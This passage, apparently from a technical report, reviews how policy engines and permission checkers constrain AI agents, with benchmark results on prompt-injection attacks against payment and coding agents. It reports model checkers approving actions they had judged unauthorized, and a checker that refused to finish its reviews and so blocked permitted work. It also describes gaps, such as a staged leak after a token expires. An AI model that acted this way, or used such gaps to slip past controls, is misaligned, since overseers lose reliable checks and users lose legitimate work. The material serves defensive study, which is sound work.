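A company can keep some of the benefit by analyzing its plain Cedar policies separately. Suppose the analysis proves that they never allow a payment over $10,000. The proof still holds after the company adds temporal policies if they are all prohibitions, because a forbid policy can only take permissions away. It would no longer hold if the company added a temporal permit, which could allow a $12,000 payment.

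AGENTCAP, the system that issues a short-lived token for each call, has an analyzer for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading customer records and emailing outsiders. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao check every pair of capabilities in a policy to see whether an agent may hold both at once. The analyzer also looks for the largest set of capabilities an agent can hold together and for tasks the rules make impossible.

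For a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the analyzer checked all 28 pairs and found six that the policy prohibits. It found no way for an agent to hold both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. It also found that no agent could ever use `delete_customer`, because a prerequisite conflicted with an exclusion. This would happen if, for instance, deleting a customer required a token for reading the record while another rule prohibited holding both tokens. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected a similar mistake in their banking policy, and the analyzer then confirmed that all six declared tasks were possible.

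The analyzer doesn't check whether the policy protects the right arguments or labels every untrusted field. Some attacks in the tests succeeded through such gaps, and the paper suggests extending the analyzer to flag them. Checking which tokens an agent can hold at once may also miss leaks that happen in stages. If an expired token no longer counts as held, an agent could read a customer's record, wait 30 seconds for the token to expire, and then get a token for email while the record is still in the model's context.

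### Observing decisions before enforcing them

A policy that passes every check can still block work that nobody anticipated, so it helps to watch its decisions on real calls before enforcing it. AgentCore's `LOG_ONLY` setting allows this for one policy or for all of them, as AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains. If a company applies the setting to one policy, AgentCore logs that policy's results and continues to enforce the others. If the company applies it where the policy engine connects to the gateway, AgentCore stops enforcing all policies, including limits that were already in force.

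A company that tried out its first payment limits in AI SDK's shadow mode would have no limits in force during the trial. It should keep another control in place, such as a low limit at the bank, or run the trial with a test account.

AgentCore counts how often a policy in `LOG_ONLY` mode would have changed a decision. AWS says that if the count stays at zero, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic, but this doesn't show that the policy works. If someone writes a $1,000 limit in cents, as 100,000, for a tool that counts in dollars, ordinary payments never reach the limit, so the count stays at zero. A test payment of $1,001 would reveal the mistake.

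The count can also mislead when several policies change together, because AgentCore tests each one separately against the policies already in force:

| Change | Count | Effect of the whole change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a broad permit with a narrow one | Zero, because the broad permit still allows everything the narrow one does | Blocks calls that only the broad permit allowed |
| Add a permit for a new tool and a forbid for amounts over $1,000 | Includes a $2,000 call that the permit would allow | The forbid still blocks the $2,000 call |

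For plain Cedar policies, comparing the complete old and new sets with Cedar Analysis avoids both problems.

The trial period is also a good time to choose a threshold for a text classifier. AWS suggests starting with a plausible value such as 0.7, collecting scores for days or weeks, and having someone read samples with high, low and middle scores. In its example, the company then enforces the policy with a threshold of 0.65. The sample command that creates this policy makes AgentCore ignore the findings of Cedar Analysis. That may be acceptable while the policy only writes to a log, but a company that copies the command should check the findings before enforcing the policy.

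### Changing a policy while agents are working

A change to a plain Cedar policy takes effect within a few seconds, and agents can continue their sessions. When a temporal policy changes, however, AgentCore ends open sessions. Their histories began under the old rules, and AWS chose not to base decisions on a history that no longer matches the policies.

Suppose a supervisor approves a $700 refund at 11:55 and the company edits a temporal policy at noon. The agent's next request fails with an HTTP 409 Conflict error. The software around the agent has to start a new session and resend the request. The new session has an empty history, so the supervisor has to approve the refund again. Software that treats the error as temporary and retries with the old session identifier will keep failing.

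A cautious rollout can cause this interruption twice, first when the company adds the temporal policy in `LOG_ONLY` mode and again when it switches the policy to enforcement. AWS's documentation states that adding or updating a temporal policy ends open sessions, and it makes no exception for policies that only write to the log. It is therefore best to make both changes when few agents are working, and to have the agents' software record completed steps so that a new session doesn't repeat a refund already issued.

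## What tests of agent policies have measured

A policy that refused every tool call would stop every attack on the purchasing agent, along with every payment. Tests therefore have to measure attacks and ordinary work together. *ActGov* (2026), which describes a system for validating agents' actions, defines the first three of these measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Attacked runs in which the attacker's goal comes about |
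| Task success without an attack | Ordinary tasks that the agent completes |
| Task success under attack | Attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task |
| False refusals | Permitted calls that the check blocks |
| Added delay | Extra time per decision or per task |

An agent can complete a task by making a payment that nobody authorized, so Santos-Grueiro scores success and authorization separately. A low attack success rate can also hide a broken check. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model as a reviewer of requests, using two answer formats. Neither format let a forbidden request through, but the model completed 71 of 80 permitted requests with one and only 10 with the other. With the worse format, the software couldn't read most of the model's answers, so it blocked those requests.

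### AGENTCAP on two benchmarks

Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. Combining the tasks with attackers' goals gives 949 attacked runs. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran all of them, and 1,054 attacked cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent, with and without AGENTCAP's short-lived tokens. They used two OpenAI models:

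| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AGENTCAP | Task success under attack, without → with | Loss of task success without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

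Some of the remaining attacks were designed to make the agent give the user a false answer instead of calling a tool, and a gate at the tool boundary can't stop those. The others got through gaps in the policy. Issuing a token added a median of 66.9 microseconds and verifying it added slightly more, both too little for a user to notice.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition once. The 3.1-point loss with GPT-4o is three of the 97 tasks. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo five times with GPT-4o and no defense, and task success had a standard deviation of two points across runs. The three lost tasks and the small gain under attack could therefore be due to chance, but the drop in attack success is far too large to be explained that way.

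Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies themselves, from descriptions of the benchmark's tools and user tasks. They fixed the policies before the runs and included no rules that recognize particular attacks, but they knew which tasks the agent would have to do. A company has to write its policy before it knows what users will request, so its policy will probably block more legitimate requests than theirs did. Both models they tested are also older than those in the latest tests, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

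### What stricter rules cost

Palumbo and colleagues compared three kinds of check on the same model and tasks. Their system, FORGE, enforces rules written in Datalog, the language that Rego extends.

| Check | Attack success | Task success without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 79.0% |
| A list of tools that a model picks for each request | 4.2% | 72.4% |
| Rules about where each argument came from | 1.7% | 57.3% |
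| No consequential action after the agent has read untrusted text | 1.5% | 32.2% |

The strictest rule stopped only slightly more attacks than the rules about arguments, and it lowered task success by another 25 points. AgentDojo's scoring counts some attacks as successful even when the agent only attempts the harmful call. If calls that FORGE refused are counted as failed attacks, the attack success rate falls to 0.8% with the argument rules and 1.0% with the strictest rule, which makes the strictest rule slightly less effective.

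### Four tests of Progent

*Progent* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes a policy for each user request and updates it as the agent works. An update normally needs approval if a solver finds that it would permit anything new. In Progent's own test with GPT-4o, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the approver accepted every update. On another benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

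Two other groups ran the version with model-written policies and found a higher cost:

| Tested by | Attack success with Progent | Task success without an attack, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| *Progent*, GPT-4o | 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-4o | about the same as AGENTCAP's 5.09% | 81.4% → 68.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, an open Gemma model, banking only | 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |

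In the second test, AGENTCAP kept task success at 78.4%, ten points above Progent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had anticipated. The test also compared policies that people had written in advance with policies that a model wrote during the run.

That difference seems to matter more than the software that enforces the rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent with policies written by people, and Progent stopped every attack, as did the paper's own system. Task success under attack was also similar, at 59.7% for Progent and 58.8% for the paper's system on banking tasks.

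Yu and colleagues traced 12 of the 16 attacks that still got past Progent to two user requests, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". Neither request named the recipient's account, so a policy based on the request alone couldn't specify the recipient. Yu and colleagues stopped these attacks with their own rule, which limits payments to known payees however the user phrases the request.

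Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the test conditions differ. Three groups tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo with no defense and measured rates of 45.6%, 39.9% and 25.2%. Reducing the rate to 5% is therefore a larger improvement from 45.6% than from 25.2%.

### A payment agent open to the public

The tests of the Open Agent Passport (OAP) used human attackers. Uchibeke, whose company develops OAP, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into making payments. By March 2026, the contest had produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 policy decisions. The headline result compares its lowest and highest levels:

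| | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any recipient, with high limits | No payments at all |
| Prize | None | $5,000 |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

The two groups of attackers differed because participants chose their own level, and the highest one attracted more persistent people. The policies also nearly determined the results. A payment at the lowest level usually broke no rule, while at the highest level OAP had to refuse every payment, even a legitimate one. The comparison shows that the engine applied its policy, but not that it could distinguish legitimate payments from illegitimate ones.

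OAP's median delay was 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network latency. A local version took 174 milliseconds because it started a separate Python process for each decision. Both delays are far longer than those of AGENTCAP's checks, but short compared with the time a model takes to respond.

A follow-up made a fairer comparison. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, replayed 4,371 of the contest's attacks on 14 models, with and without the check. At the three middle levels, the policy permitted payments to some recipients and not to others:

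| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

Across the 68,970 combinations of model and attack that were run both with and without the check, there were 105 failures without it and none with it. Payments still went through with the check in place, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. One contest session supplied 67 of the 140 failures, so they are less varied than the total suggests. Treating each of the 790 sessions as one observation, Uchibeke calculates that the true failure rate per session with the check could still be as high as 0.38%.

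The test counted zero payments to recipients who weren't on the company's list. A working check should produce that result, because the policy refused any recipient not on the list. If the company had put the wrong account on the list, the test would have counted payments to that account as permitted. Every request in the test was an attack, so the test didn't measure how often the policy refuses legitimate requests.

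### Models as permission checkers

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can hand some approvals to a second model, which decides whether an action is within the user's request. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested these checkers in three products. On 128 software operations tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, the agents proposed 143 actions that the benchmark's answers forbade. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of these, depending on the product. They also blocked some permitted actions, and the difference in blocking rates between permitted and forbidden actions was not statistically significant.

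Most of these mistakes began with the request. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that forbade them appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A user might ask for the deletion of old files from certain tickets without saying that colleagues' files should stay. Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

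| Product | Wrong approvals, before → after | False refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stronger models did not make up for the missing rules. In Codex and Qwen Code, they approved slightly more forbidden actions. In Claude Code, wrong approvals fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to complete its reviews and the product blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false refusals rose from 23 to 134.

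One of the added statements limits deletion to files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the login component. It translates directly into Cedar:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"delete_file", resource)
when {
    resource.lane == "dev" &&
    resource.owner == User::"alex" &&
    resource.component == "auth"
};
```

The Cedar policy applies all three conditions every time, regardless of an action's scale or reversibility. Codex's checker, by contrast, sometimes approved actions it had identified as unauthorized. In one run with the added rules, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had identified as unauthorized and rated as medium risk, nearly always on the grounds that they were small, limited or reversible.

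A fixed rule still works only if the checker has the right facts. When the command to cancel a job contained only a number, the checker couldn't identify the job's owner. Across the models that Yang and colleagues tried, the rate of wrong approvals for these cancellations stayed at 60% with the added rules, but fell to 4% when the checker could read earlier tool results. With Cedar, the enforcement point would have to look up the owner.

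A fixed rule also has to be complete. If its writer omits the ownership condition, Cedar allows the deletion of every colleague's files in that component. Yang and colleagues took their statements from the benchmark's answers, so the statements were complete, and they didn't test partial or incorrect ones. Stating the rules also helped the agents themselves: when all three repeated the 128 tasks with the added statements, none proposed a forbidden action.

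Jing and colleagues tested what happens when a model receives the whole policy. They took 1,215 requests from public examples for Cedar and OpenFGA and used the engines' own decisions as the correct answers:

| Model | Correct | Forbidden requests approved, out of 448 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 84.2% | not reported separately |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 |

Safeguard erred mainly by refusing permitted requests (174 of 767). Requiring both Safeguard and the best model to agree removed the one wrong approval but blocked 171 more permitted requests. Since the engine's answer is correct by definition, there is little reason to have a model apply a rule that Cedar can express. A model is more useful for rules about meaning, which Cedar can't check.

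### Compliance over a whole workflow

A series of permitted calls can still break a procedure, for example if a telephone company's agent changes a customer's settings before diagnosing the fault. In *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a model turns a written policy into a graph of required steps. Each time the customer writes, a second model identifies which steps are complete and gives the agent its next instructions.

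They tested this with GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench, in which simulated customers contact an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts:

| Company | Agent alone | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Telephone company | 19.3% | 61.4% |

The gain for the shop is small enough to be due to chance. The gain is largest for the telephone company, whose policy has by far the most steps that must happen in a fixed order.

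An agent can skip steps and still reach the right result, so Kang and colleagues also checked the order of events in 160 telephone company runs. The agent reached the right result by a valid procedure in 17.5% of runs on its own and in 56.2% with PolicyGuide. With a guard that checked only the calls that change data, the rate was 13.1%, because the guard did not control the earlier steps.

PolicyGuide is weaker than a gate in other ways. It blocks the first unauthorized change after each customer message but allows the change if the agent immediately tries again. If the checking model fails, the agent continues. The checks also cost about $0.40 per conversation.

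Some procedural rules can run in an ordinary engine. Palumbo and colleagues wrote an airline's and a shop's rules in Datalog, which raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. The median decision took less than a millisecond. Blocking a wrong call helped here because the agent received the reason and could correct itself.

### Why a zero on a benchmark may not carry over

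Take again the limit of 100,000 that someone wrote in cents for a payment tool that counts in dollars. Tests of the engine, the policy and the whole deployment would give different results:

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Does Cedar refuse an amount of 100,001? | pass |
| Policy | Does the policy refuse a payment of $1,001? | **fail** |
| Whole deployment, attacked with payments to unknown accounts | Does any money reach the attacker? | pass, because the list of approved suppliers blocks the payments |

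The deployment test shows zero successful attacks even though the payment limit is a hundred times too high. The test would reveal this mistake only if it included a large payment to an approved supplier. A result of zero therefore applies only to the tools, rules and attacks tested, and a company that writes new rules for other tools has to test those rules itself.

An attack success rate of zero can also be due to the model rather than the policy. In a small test with 20 attacked runs per condition, *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that two current models resisted every attack without any defense, so a gateway couldn't lower the rate further. The gateway's strict list of payees did cut task success in runs without an attack from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

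*Sapien* (2026) takes the model's resistance out of the test. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and examines whether the policy allows any series of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. The policies come from a model that writes rules for each request, including rules about arguments and the order of calls. The table compares them with simple lists of permitted tools:

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by Sapien's policies | Attacks blocked by tool lists |
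|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 93.2–95.2% | 82.7–86.8% |
| Toolathlon | 64.6% | 32.4% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks than AgentDojo and more than 600 tools, and the attacks also differ. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so removing that tool stops them. For Toolathlon, the researchers chose goals that an attacker could reach with the task's own tools. A purchasing agent is open to this second kind of attack because it needs the same payment tool that a thief would use.

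Policies can also be tested without an agent. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from an airline's and a shop's written policies. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. One instruction, to authenticate the customer before any action, had become a rule that blocked the lookups needed for authentication. Such a rule would score well on an attack benchmark because it stops the agent from starting any work, harmful or not. Model-written policies can also be too permissive. In *RAISE*, GPT-6 Astra's policies failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive access.

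Replaying old calls can reveal rules that are well formed but too strict. Yu and colleagues ran their rules over recorded conversations and found that one rule in a trial domain would have refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in successful runs. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar test, which replayed a medical-records agent's recorded runs through Cedar. Many of those runs only looked up information and never tried to change a record, so a low share of blocked runs didn't mean the policy was weak.

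### Tests of each kind of rule

Most of these tests combine several rules, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. The four kinds have received unequal attention:

| Kind of rule | Closest separate test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Tool lists in Palumbo and colleagues' test | Attack success fell from 25.2% to 4.2% |
| Monetary bounds | Limits in Uchibeke's replay | 13 of 187 refused calls exceeded a limit |
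| Intent hashes | Scripted requests in Fatmi's and Wu and colleagues' tests | No authorization ran twice |
| Approvals | A required approval in Palumbo and colleagues' drug-safety test | Unauthorized database queries fell from 40 to 0 |

Capabilities have the most evidence from tests. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested parts of AGENTCAP in small scripted scenarios, where it rejected all nine attempts to widen or reuse delegated authority and both forbidden combinations of permissions. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a useful control for such tests, in which the agent was first moved into the restricted environment with every tool still available. This would reveal any effect of the move itself.

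There is little evidence on spending limits. Of the 187 calls that OAP refused in the replay, 148 named a forbidden recipient, and the results don't separate daily totals from limits on single payments. The tests didn't include several agents trying to overspend a shared budget at once, which is when running totals are most likely to fail. The scripted tests of intent hashes covered repeated use, but not whether the authorized description matched what a person wanted.

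In the drug-safety test, agents needed approval before querying a government database of drug labels. They got it by calling a registration tool, so no person had to read the requests. The agents still reached the right answer in all 15 runs, five for each of three questions. The average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 because the agents had to retry after refusals.

*Progent* included a human reviewer, who checked the first policy and every update that widened it. Attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, and the reviewer had to decide on only 6% of updates. This shows what careful review can achieve, but the test didn't measure how well a manager would review the fortieth payment of the day. OAP's first test ran before the software for referring calls to a person existed.

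### Evidence from deployed systems

Some tests used products that people already work with. Yang and colleagues tested released versions of three coding agents, though on benchmark tasks. Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to OpenClaw and to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, where it stopped the agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. OAP's contest ran as a live service, but with a simulated bank.

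None of these studies followed a company's agents through months of ordinary work. A company would have to collect that evidence itself, for example by having someone review a sample of refused calls each week and record how many should have been allowed. Jing and colleagues warn that users frustrated by repeated false refusals may turn the check off or give the agent broader permissions, which none of the benchmark scores measure.
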